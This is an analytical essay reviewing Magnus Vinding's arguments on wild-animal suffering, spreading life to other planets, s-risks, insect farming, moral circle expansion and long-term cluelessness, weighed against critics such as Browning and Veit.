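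Recreating wild-animal suffering in simulations could matter more than spreading it to Mars. Vinding cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10⁶⁰ if human minds can run on other hardware. Those figures concern humans, but if a similar ratio held for animals, simulated wild animals could outnumber living ones by a factor of 10²⁶. In *Reasoned Politics*, Vinding supports the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposal to ban research that aims to create artificial consciousness or risks doing so. Vinding thinks a ban on new forms of suffering may be easier to achieve than an end to animal farming, because such suffering does not yet exist on a large scale.

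### The case against creating new ecosystems

Academic writers have developed the ethical argument further than Vinding has. Horta and Rozas argue that longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, rests on the premises that people can influence the long-term future and that what happens then is very important. Neither premise is only about humans, so anyone who gives animals some moral weight should also care about their long-term future.

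They see a similar danger on Earth. Climate change will make cold regions more habitable, so they expect the number of land animals to grow, even as the number of species falls. Animals that have many young are the quickest to colonise new territory, and most of those young die early. A newly terraformed planet would presumably favour the same animals.

In *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, Gary David O'Brien argues that natural selection would make suffering common on a planet seeded with life too, because it favours scarcity and conflict. He also draws on the ethics of having children to argue that those who create sentient beings owe them a reasonable chance of flourishing, which people who launch microbes at a distant star cannot provide.

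*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* aims to persuade people who don't believe that suffering outweighs happiness in nature. It considers the objection that if creating wild animals is wrong, people ought to destroy the ones that already exist. It replies that someone can condemn conceiving a child in order to abandon it and still not want to kill orphans. It adds that a civilisation that doesn't seed a planet can still do so later, while one that does probably cannot undo it. This should matter to anyone who is unsure whether wild lives are good.

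The paper is less convincing when it argues that evolution directly favours suffering because punishment steers behaviour better than reward. That gives some reason to expect pain wherever animals evolve, but it doesn't show how much, and Groff's point that suffering burdens an organism is a reason to expect less. The paper also doesn't weigh the animals' suffering against benefits to humans. People who want to settle Mars to protect humanity from extinction could accept most of its argument and still go, though they would need a reason to bring wild animals.

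Vinding's argument against spreading wildlife to other planets takes fewer steps, because on his principle no amount of happiness there could make up for the extreme suffering. It is also easier for him to act on than the case for helping animals on Earth. Delon and Purves's objection to large interventions does not apply, because leaving a lifeless planet alone disturbs no ecosystem and harms no existing animal.

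### Reasons to doubt the forecast

Advanced technology might mean that space colonisation involves little wildlife. Tomasik expects most spacefaring life to be digital, because a civilisation able to seed planets would probably also send self-replicating spacecraft. Machines do not need breathable air, so terraforming would be much less useful if they did the colonising. One reader suggests in a comment on *Wild animal welfare in the far future* that AI and tiny robots might monitor and manage most places on Earth or even in the universe, though not necessarily for the animals' benefit.

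Vinding expects wild-animal suffering to remain a dominant problem for centuries at least, partly because people have no economic incentive to reduce it, whereas cheaper alternatives may help to end animal farming. This is a good reason to expect the problem to persist on Earth, where wild animals reproduce without human help, but not to expect it to spread, since taking animals to another planet would be expensive and somebody would have to want to do it. The forecast that it will spread therefore depends on people like Mautner and Gros gaining resources, or on wildlife coming along as a by-product of human settlement. If digital minds replace living animals, Vinding can still point to "analogs", but the risk is then no longer among the least speculative.

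Moral progress might also prevent the harm, but Horta and Rozas argue that nobody can count on it, and that people who use it as a reason not to promote concern for animals make it less likely. They add that future people could spread suffering through indifference alone. This is a sound argument against complacency, but it does not show how probable the bad outcome is. Future people might also try to design ecosystems with little suffering. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* mentions the philosopher Oskari Sivula's call for research into this, but adds that nobody has argued that such an effort is likely, let alone likely to succeed.

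Another objection is that animals may already live on other planets. Milan Ćirković, quoted in the same paper, wrote in 2019 that if humanity stays at home and dies out, wild animals will go on suffering on Earth and on countless other habitable worlds. A reviewer of *Suffering-Focused Ethics* also complained that Vinding leaves life beyond Earth out of his calculations. If such animals exist, human visitors might one day help them, and opposing space colonisation in general would have a downside that Vinding has not considered.

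Vinding does not answer this objection in Chapter 14, though he does warn against dogmatic opposition to colonisation, because he would rather have compassionate people lead expansion if it is unavoidable. The objection does not justify seeding lifeless planets, since that would not help any animal that already exists. How strong it is when applied to colonisation in general depends on whether there are suffering animals within reach, which nobody knows, and on whether humans would treat them better than they have treated wild animals on Earth.

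## How much priority does he give wild animals in reducing risks of vast future suffering?

Vinding thinks wild-animal suffering deserves far more attention than it gets. In *Ten Biases Against Prioritizing Wild-Animal Suffering*, he calls it "a decent candidate" for people who want to reduce suffering in the long-term future, but he considers general suffering-focused research (research on how best to reduce suffering of any kind) "somewhat better".

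He rates work on wild-animal suffering highly because no other existing source of suffering is as large, he expects it to last for centuries, and people can already take steps against it. He also expects side benefits. Such work might make people less willing to take wild animals to other planets, and it gets them used to taking large numbers seriously and feeling responsible for suffering they did not cause.

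### Why he ranks general research higher

Chapter 14 of *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, on s-risks, helps to explain the ranking. Vinding weighs how much suffering an outcome would involve by how likely it is. He thinks the overall probability of an s-risk coming true is far from negligible, partly because vast suffering could come about in many unrelated ways. To use invented figures, if there were ten independent ways, each with a 2 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. Someone who worked only on keeping wildlife out of space would be addressing one of the ten.

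He therefore recommends work that would help against many s-risks at once, such as research, cooperation with people who hold other values, and promoting concern for suffering. In Chapter 12 he argues that promoting concern is safer than trying to shape particular technologies, because nobody knows which technologies will matter. Factory farming needed big farms, trucks and slaughterhouses, and he doubts that focusing on any one of them would have been the best way to reduce the harm. People who care about suffering can also change what they work on as they learn more.

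His emphasis on cooperation is another reason not to make wildlife the main focus. He points out that some futures would be so terrible that people with almost any values would want to prevent them. Work against those futures could therefore attract wide support. Many people would welcome a planet full of wild animals, so it is not one of those futures.

Research and concern reduce suffering only when someone eventually acts on a particular problem. Vinding writes that people with expertise in a field may do the most good within it, so an ecologist could accept his ranking and still choose to study wild animals.

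### The comparison with factory farming

In Chapter 14, Vinding used factory farming in space as his concrete example of an s-risk. In the later *Ten Biases*, he judges that people are more likely to spread wild-animal suffering to space than to spread factory farming there, because he expects factory farming to become obsolete.

He argues that keeping an animal alive to eat it is inefficient when people could grow meat directly or replace it with plants. Animal farming also threatens public health through diseases that pass from animals to humans, antibiotic-resistant bacteria and heart disease. These are reasons to abandon it even for people who care nothing about animals. He sees no similar incentives to help wild animals, so their interests depend much more on advocacy.

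The incentives against farming may be weaker than Vinding suggests. Feeding crops to animals has long been inefficient, but people who like meat have paid more for it. Browning and Veit, in *Longtermism and Animals* (2025), note that intensive farms receive subsidies and that other people bear the harm to health and the environment. Harm that falls on the public gives farmers no financial reason to stop. Browning and Veit also write that settlers on other planets might keep farm animals as an easy source of protein. In a 2022 preprint of the chapter, they observed that the number of intensively farmed animals was still rising even as more people became vegan. Present growth does not refute Vinding's forecast, which concerns the long run, but the forecast is too uncertain to rely on when planning.

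Vinding is also slightly too categorical about wild animals, since governments vaccinate wild foxes against rabies to protect people and pets. But such incentives cover few species and diseases, and nobody has a commercial reason to help, for example, young fish that are starving.

Even if animal farming will end anyway, ending it sooner would spare many animals. Browning and Veit estimate that farms raise and kill about 70 billion chickens a year. To rank wild animals higher, Vinding needs to show that helping them has better long-term effects. He accepts that opposing factory farming now might help prevent similar practices later, but thinks work on wild-animal suffering would do this and more. He finds it hard to imagine a society that helps animals in nature while neglecting the ones it farms. A society that stops exploiting animals but leaves wild ones to suffer seems more plausible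 to him, because he thinks actively helping others takes more moral sophistication than not harming them.

Vinding is probably right that a society could give up animal farming and still ignore wild animals, since many vegans already hold that combination of views. The other half of his argument is harder to accept if the public is, as he suspects, more open to helping wild animals than to veganism. A society with those attitudes could vaccinate deer, feed starving birds and go on eating chickens. He could reply that a few rescues fall far short of addressing wild-animal suffering, and that people prepared to help wild fish and insects on a large scale would surely have stopped farming them. That seems likely, but only at the end of a long process, and partial progress for wild animals before then might do little for farmed ones.

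### What happened with insect farming

Incentives can also expand animal farming, as Vinding's writing on insects shows. In August 2021 the EU allowed farmers to feed insects to chickens and pigs. It approved mealworms and migratory locusts for human consumption that year, and house crickets in February 2022. In *The catastrophic rise of insect farming*, Vinding called the decisions disastrous and noted that the EU was reviewing applications for nine more kinds of insect.

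Vinding expects efficiency to count against animal farming, but it was part of the appeal of insect farming. Faunalytics' *Challenges In Understanding Farmed Insect Welfare* links the industry's growth to demand for more sustainable protein. It puts the number of farmed insects at over a trillion a year, possibly rising to eight trillion by 2030, compared with 79 billion birds and land mammals slaughtered on farms. A food system could therefore become more efficient while involving over a hundred times as many animals.

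Vinding thinks the EU's decisions raised s-risks somewhat by making it more likely that people will one day harm insects and other small animals on an astronomical scale. An industry is harder to ban once it has money, lobbyists and regular customers. He believes animal advocates could have made this outcome less likely if they had funded research and campaigned early. He quotes Abraham Rowe, who predicted that neglecting insect farming might become one of the largest regrets of effective animal advocates.

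Mother Jones' *Bugs Were Supposed to be the Future of Food* (2026) reports that the industry is now collapsing, which makes the figure of eight trillion look doubtful. The momentum that Vinding feared has not lasted, and the collapse fits his broader view that animal farming may fail for commercial reasons. But the EU's approvals remain in place, so companies could try again if their costs fell. The industry boomed and collapsed within about five years, which is a reason to doubt long-range forecasts about incentives, including the forecast that factory farming will become obsolete.

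### Long-term nebulousness bias

Insect farming is also one of Vinding's examples of "long-term nebulousness bias", his name for longtermists' tendency to overlook concrete problems in favour of speculative ones. Longtermists have many hypothetical problems to choose from and little data, so they rely on speculation and easily become overconfident in it. According to Vinding, they may then pass over a problem like wild-animal suffering because it does not resemble the "ultimate thing" that would improve the far future more than anything else. He doubts that anyone will ever find such a thing. With insects, he suspects people worried about s-risks assumed the important policy decisions lay far in the future, although the EU was already making some of them.

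In *Distrusting salience*, Vinding adds that people give too much weight to whichever scenario stands out. Someone who assigns three hypotheses probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent will tend to treat the most likely one as true and forget the other two, even though their combined probability is also 50 percent. Describing one kind of risk in detail can also make it seem more likely. He advises people to work out concrete scenarios for neglected risks and to seek criticism from outside their own group.

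Vinding has a point about evidence, since it is much easier to check whether vaccinating wild animals reduces illness than whether plans for the minds of the year 3000 will work. But only the present suffering is concrete. The idea that helping wild animals now will stop people from taking them to space centuries later is as speculative as much of what longtermists believe. General research on s-risks, which Vinding ranks higher, is even more exposed to the bias. In Chapter 14, he does ask s-risk researchers to be humble and warns them against confidence in speculative hypotheses.

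### How a wider moral circle could increase suffering

Advocacy for wild animals is a form of moral circle expansion, the extension of moral concern to more kinds of beings. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Longtermism and animal advocacy* calls this a plausible longtermist priority, depending, for example, on how easily people can change society and whether today's values will last. In *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*, Vinding raises the concern that moral circle expansion could make things worse even if it succeeds.

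He quotes Tomasik, who observes that most people who care about wild animals want to preserve the habitats in which those animals suffer. People who come to care about digital minds might likewise create as many happy ones as possible and accept the risk that others would suffer. *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* gives the example of Susan, who believes that animals matter but also that existing is always better than not existing, and so supports factory farming. Mistakes like hers do less damage if people later correct them, but they would be much more serious if something, such as an all-powerful AI, locked in humanity's values first.

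Vinding uses a calculation from his book on effective altruism to show how much depends on the trade-offs people accept between happiness and suffering. He compares a strict rule, which forbids creating any of the worst suffering in exchange for any amount of happiness, with a lenient rule, which allows one day of such suffering for every ten years of sublime happiness. He then imagines that humanity colonises space and creates 10³⁰ beings who each live for 100 years.

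- Together they live for 10³⁰ × 100 = 10³² years.
- Ten years contain about 3,650 days, so the lenient rule allows roughly 10³² ÷ 3,650, or 2.7 × 10²⁸ years of the worst suffering.
- If the rule required 10¹⁵ times as much happiness for each day of suffering, it would still allow about 2.7 × 10¹³ years, or 27 trillion.

The size of the total may not persuade someone who accepts the lenient rule, because the ratio of happiness to suffering is the same for one being as for 10³⁰. The calculation is more useful for showing that a rule can sound demanding and still permit enormous suffering. How the suffering is distributed matters more than the total. Each life could contain ten terrible days, or about 2.7 × 10²⁶ beings could suffer for their entire lives while everyone else was blissful. Many people who would accept ten such days for themselves would refuse happiness that depended on a stranger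 being tortured for a century.

Wild animals would not meet even the lenient rule, since nobody thinks they are sublimely happy. Vinding worries that many popular moral views set much looser conditions for creating more lives.

He still considers moral circle expansion "quite beneficial in expectation", and thinks there is a low but significant chance that a narrower circle would lead to less suffering. But he would rather promote suffering-focused values, and would most like to promote both together. Suffering-focused values that covered only humans would leave out nearly all sentient beings, and a wider moral circle could still let vast amounts of suffering continue if people tolerated it.

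Following this advice would affect how advocates talk about nature. Films of majestic wolves may win support for wildlife, but that could mean support for more wolves and more prey. Vinding would want audiences to think about what individual animals go through, though it is harder to win support for that message.

It also invites the objection that promoting one's own values is uncooperative, because it takes resources from people with other values. Vinding replies that everyone has an interest in hearing the best arguments for views they might reject, a point he takes from John Stuart Mill. He also cites a survey in which about a third of respondents thought minimising suffering should be the main aim of future civilisation. Some of them may have been thinking only of humans, and few probably had in mind his view that extreme suffering outranks everything else.

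### Longtermism for animals without a focus on suffering

Browning and Veit favor a wide moral circle but don't share Vinding's priorities. They estimate there are over 100,000 other vertebrates for every human. If the future matters because so many people will live in it, they argue, it should also matter because of the even larger number of animals. Gary David O'Brien (2024) and Horta and Rozas also extend longtermism to animals, and Vinding doesn't disagree with any of this.

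Vinding disagrees with Browning and Veit about what to aim for. Browning and Veit want there to be few animals in the future if those animals' lives will be bad, and many if their lives will be good. In the preprint, they wrote that a future with many happy animals would be far more valuable than one that merely lacked suffering ones. They suggested that if dogs could be as happy as humans at less cost, people might have reason to create more dogs and fewer humans. For wild animals, they would rather improve lives than reduce numbers, perhaps by making animals happier with gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a population.

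On Vinding's principle, the happy animals in such a future could not make up for any that suffered extremely. He could support efforts to reduce the suffering of existing wild animals, but he would have no comparable reason to increase their numbers afterwards. Browning and Veit could object that he is ignoring an enormous good. For now the disagreement makes little practical difference, since all three want to end factory farming and think changing people's values could have lasting benefits. It would become urgent if humans learned to create ecosystems in which most animals lived well and a few died in agony.

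### Whether anyone can predict long-term effects

These rankings all depend on people being able to tell which actions would improve the distant future. *The Cluelessness Objection* presents the philosopher James Lenman's argument that nobody has any idea what an action's long-term effects will be. Delon and Purves have a similar doubt about large interventions in ecosystems, but Lenman's objection applies to almost everything people do. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Vinding quotes, concludes that it would undermine the reasons to work on causes effective altruists favour.

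Vinding is not convinced that people are completely clueless about the long-term effects of their actions, but in *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* he considers what would follow if they were. He imagines someone who gives 95 percent of their credence to the view that all consequences matter equally, however distant, and 5 percent to the view that only consequences people can realistically assess matter. If long-term effects are unknowable, this person can't use the first view to choose between actions. They can still use the second, so they have reason to follow it, however little credence they give it.

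He illustrates the restricted view with models in which consequences count for less the further in the future they are. In one, the population grows steadily, and 99 percent of the value that people can influence lies within the next 700 years. In another, with a different discount rate and faster growth to represent expansion into space, virtually all of that value lies within 10,000 years.

A commenter on the essay objects that this only works if the restricted views agree with one another. A donation to the Humane Slaughter Association might reduce suffering at first, but if it raised the price of meat from larger animals, it might later increase wild-animal suffering. Someone who considered only the short term would favour the donation, while someone who looked further ahead might oppose it. Vinding answers that his approach does not depend on discount rates. The commenter replies that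 any limit still needs a reason for being where it is, and Vinding concedes in the essay that the exact limit is likely to remain an open problem.

Vinding appeals to virtue as well as consequences. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, he imagines a general whose soldiers are torturing people. A compassionate general would order them to stop without first working out the effects on the distant future. He argues that compassion can also guide choices about effectiveness. A virtuous person who could save either 10 chickens or 1,000 from being boiled alive would save the 1,000.

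These cases are persuasive because the benefit is obvious and there is no other apparent victim. Situations in nature are rarely this simple. Someone rescuing a fox, for example, needs more than compassion to decide how to weigh its interests against those of the mice it will eat.

If Vinding had to rely on these replies, his ranking might change. Research on s-risks would lose much of its appeal, because most of its importance comes from effects in the distant future. Work on wild-animal suffering would lose less, because so much of that suffering exists now. But Delon and Purves's objection would still apply. The side effects of changing an ecosystem can appear within a few years, so ignoring the far future would make it no easier to know whether a large intervention had helped.
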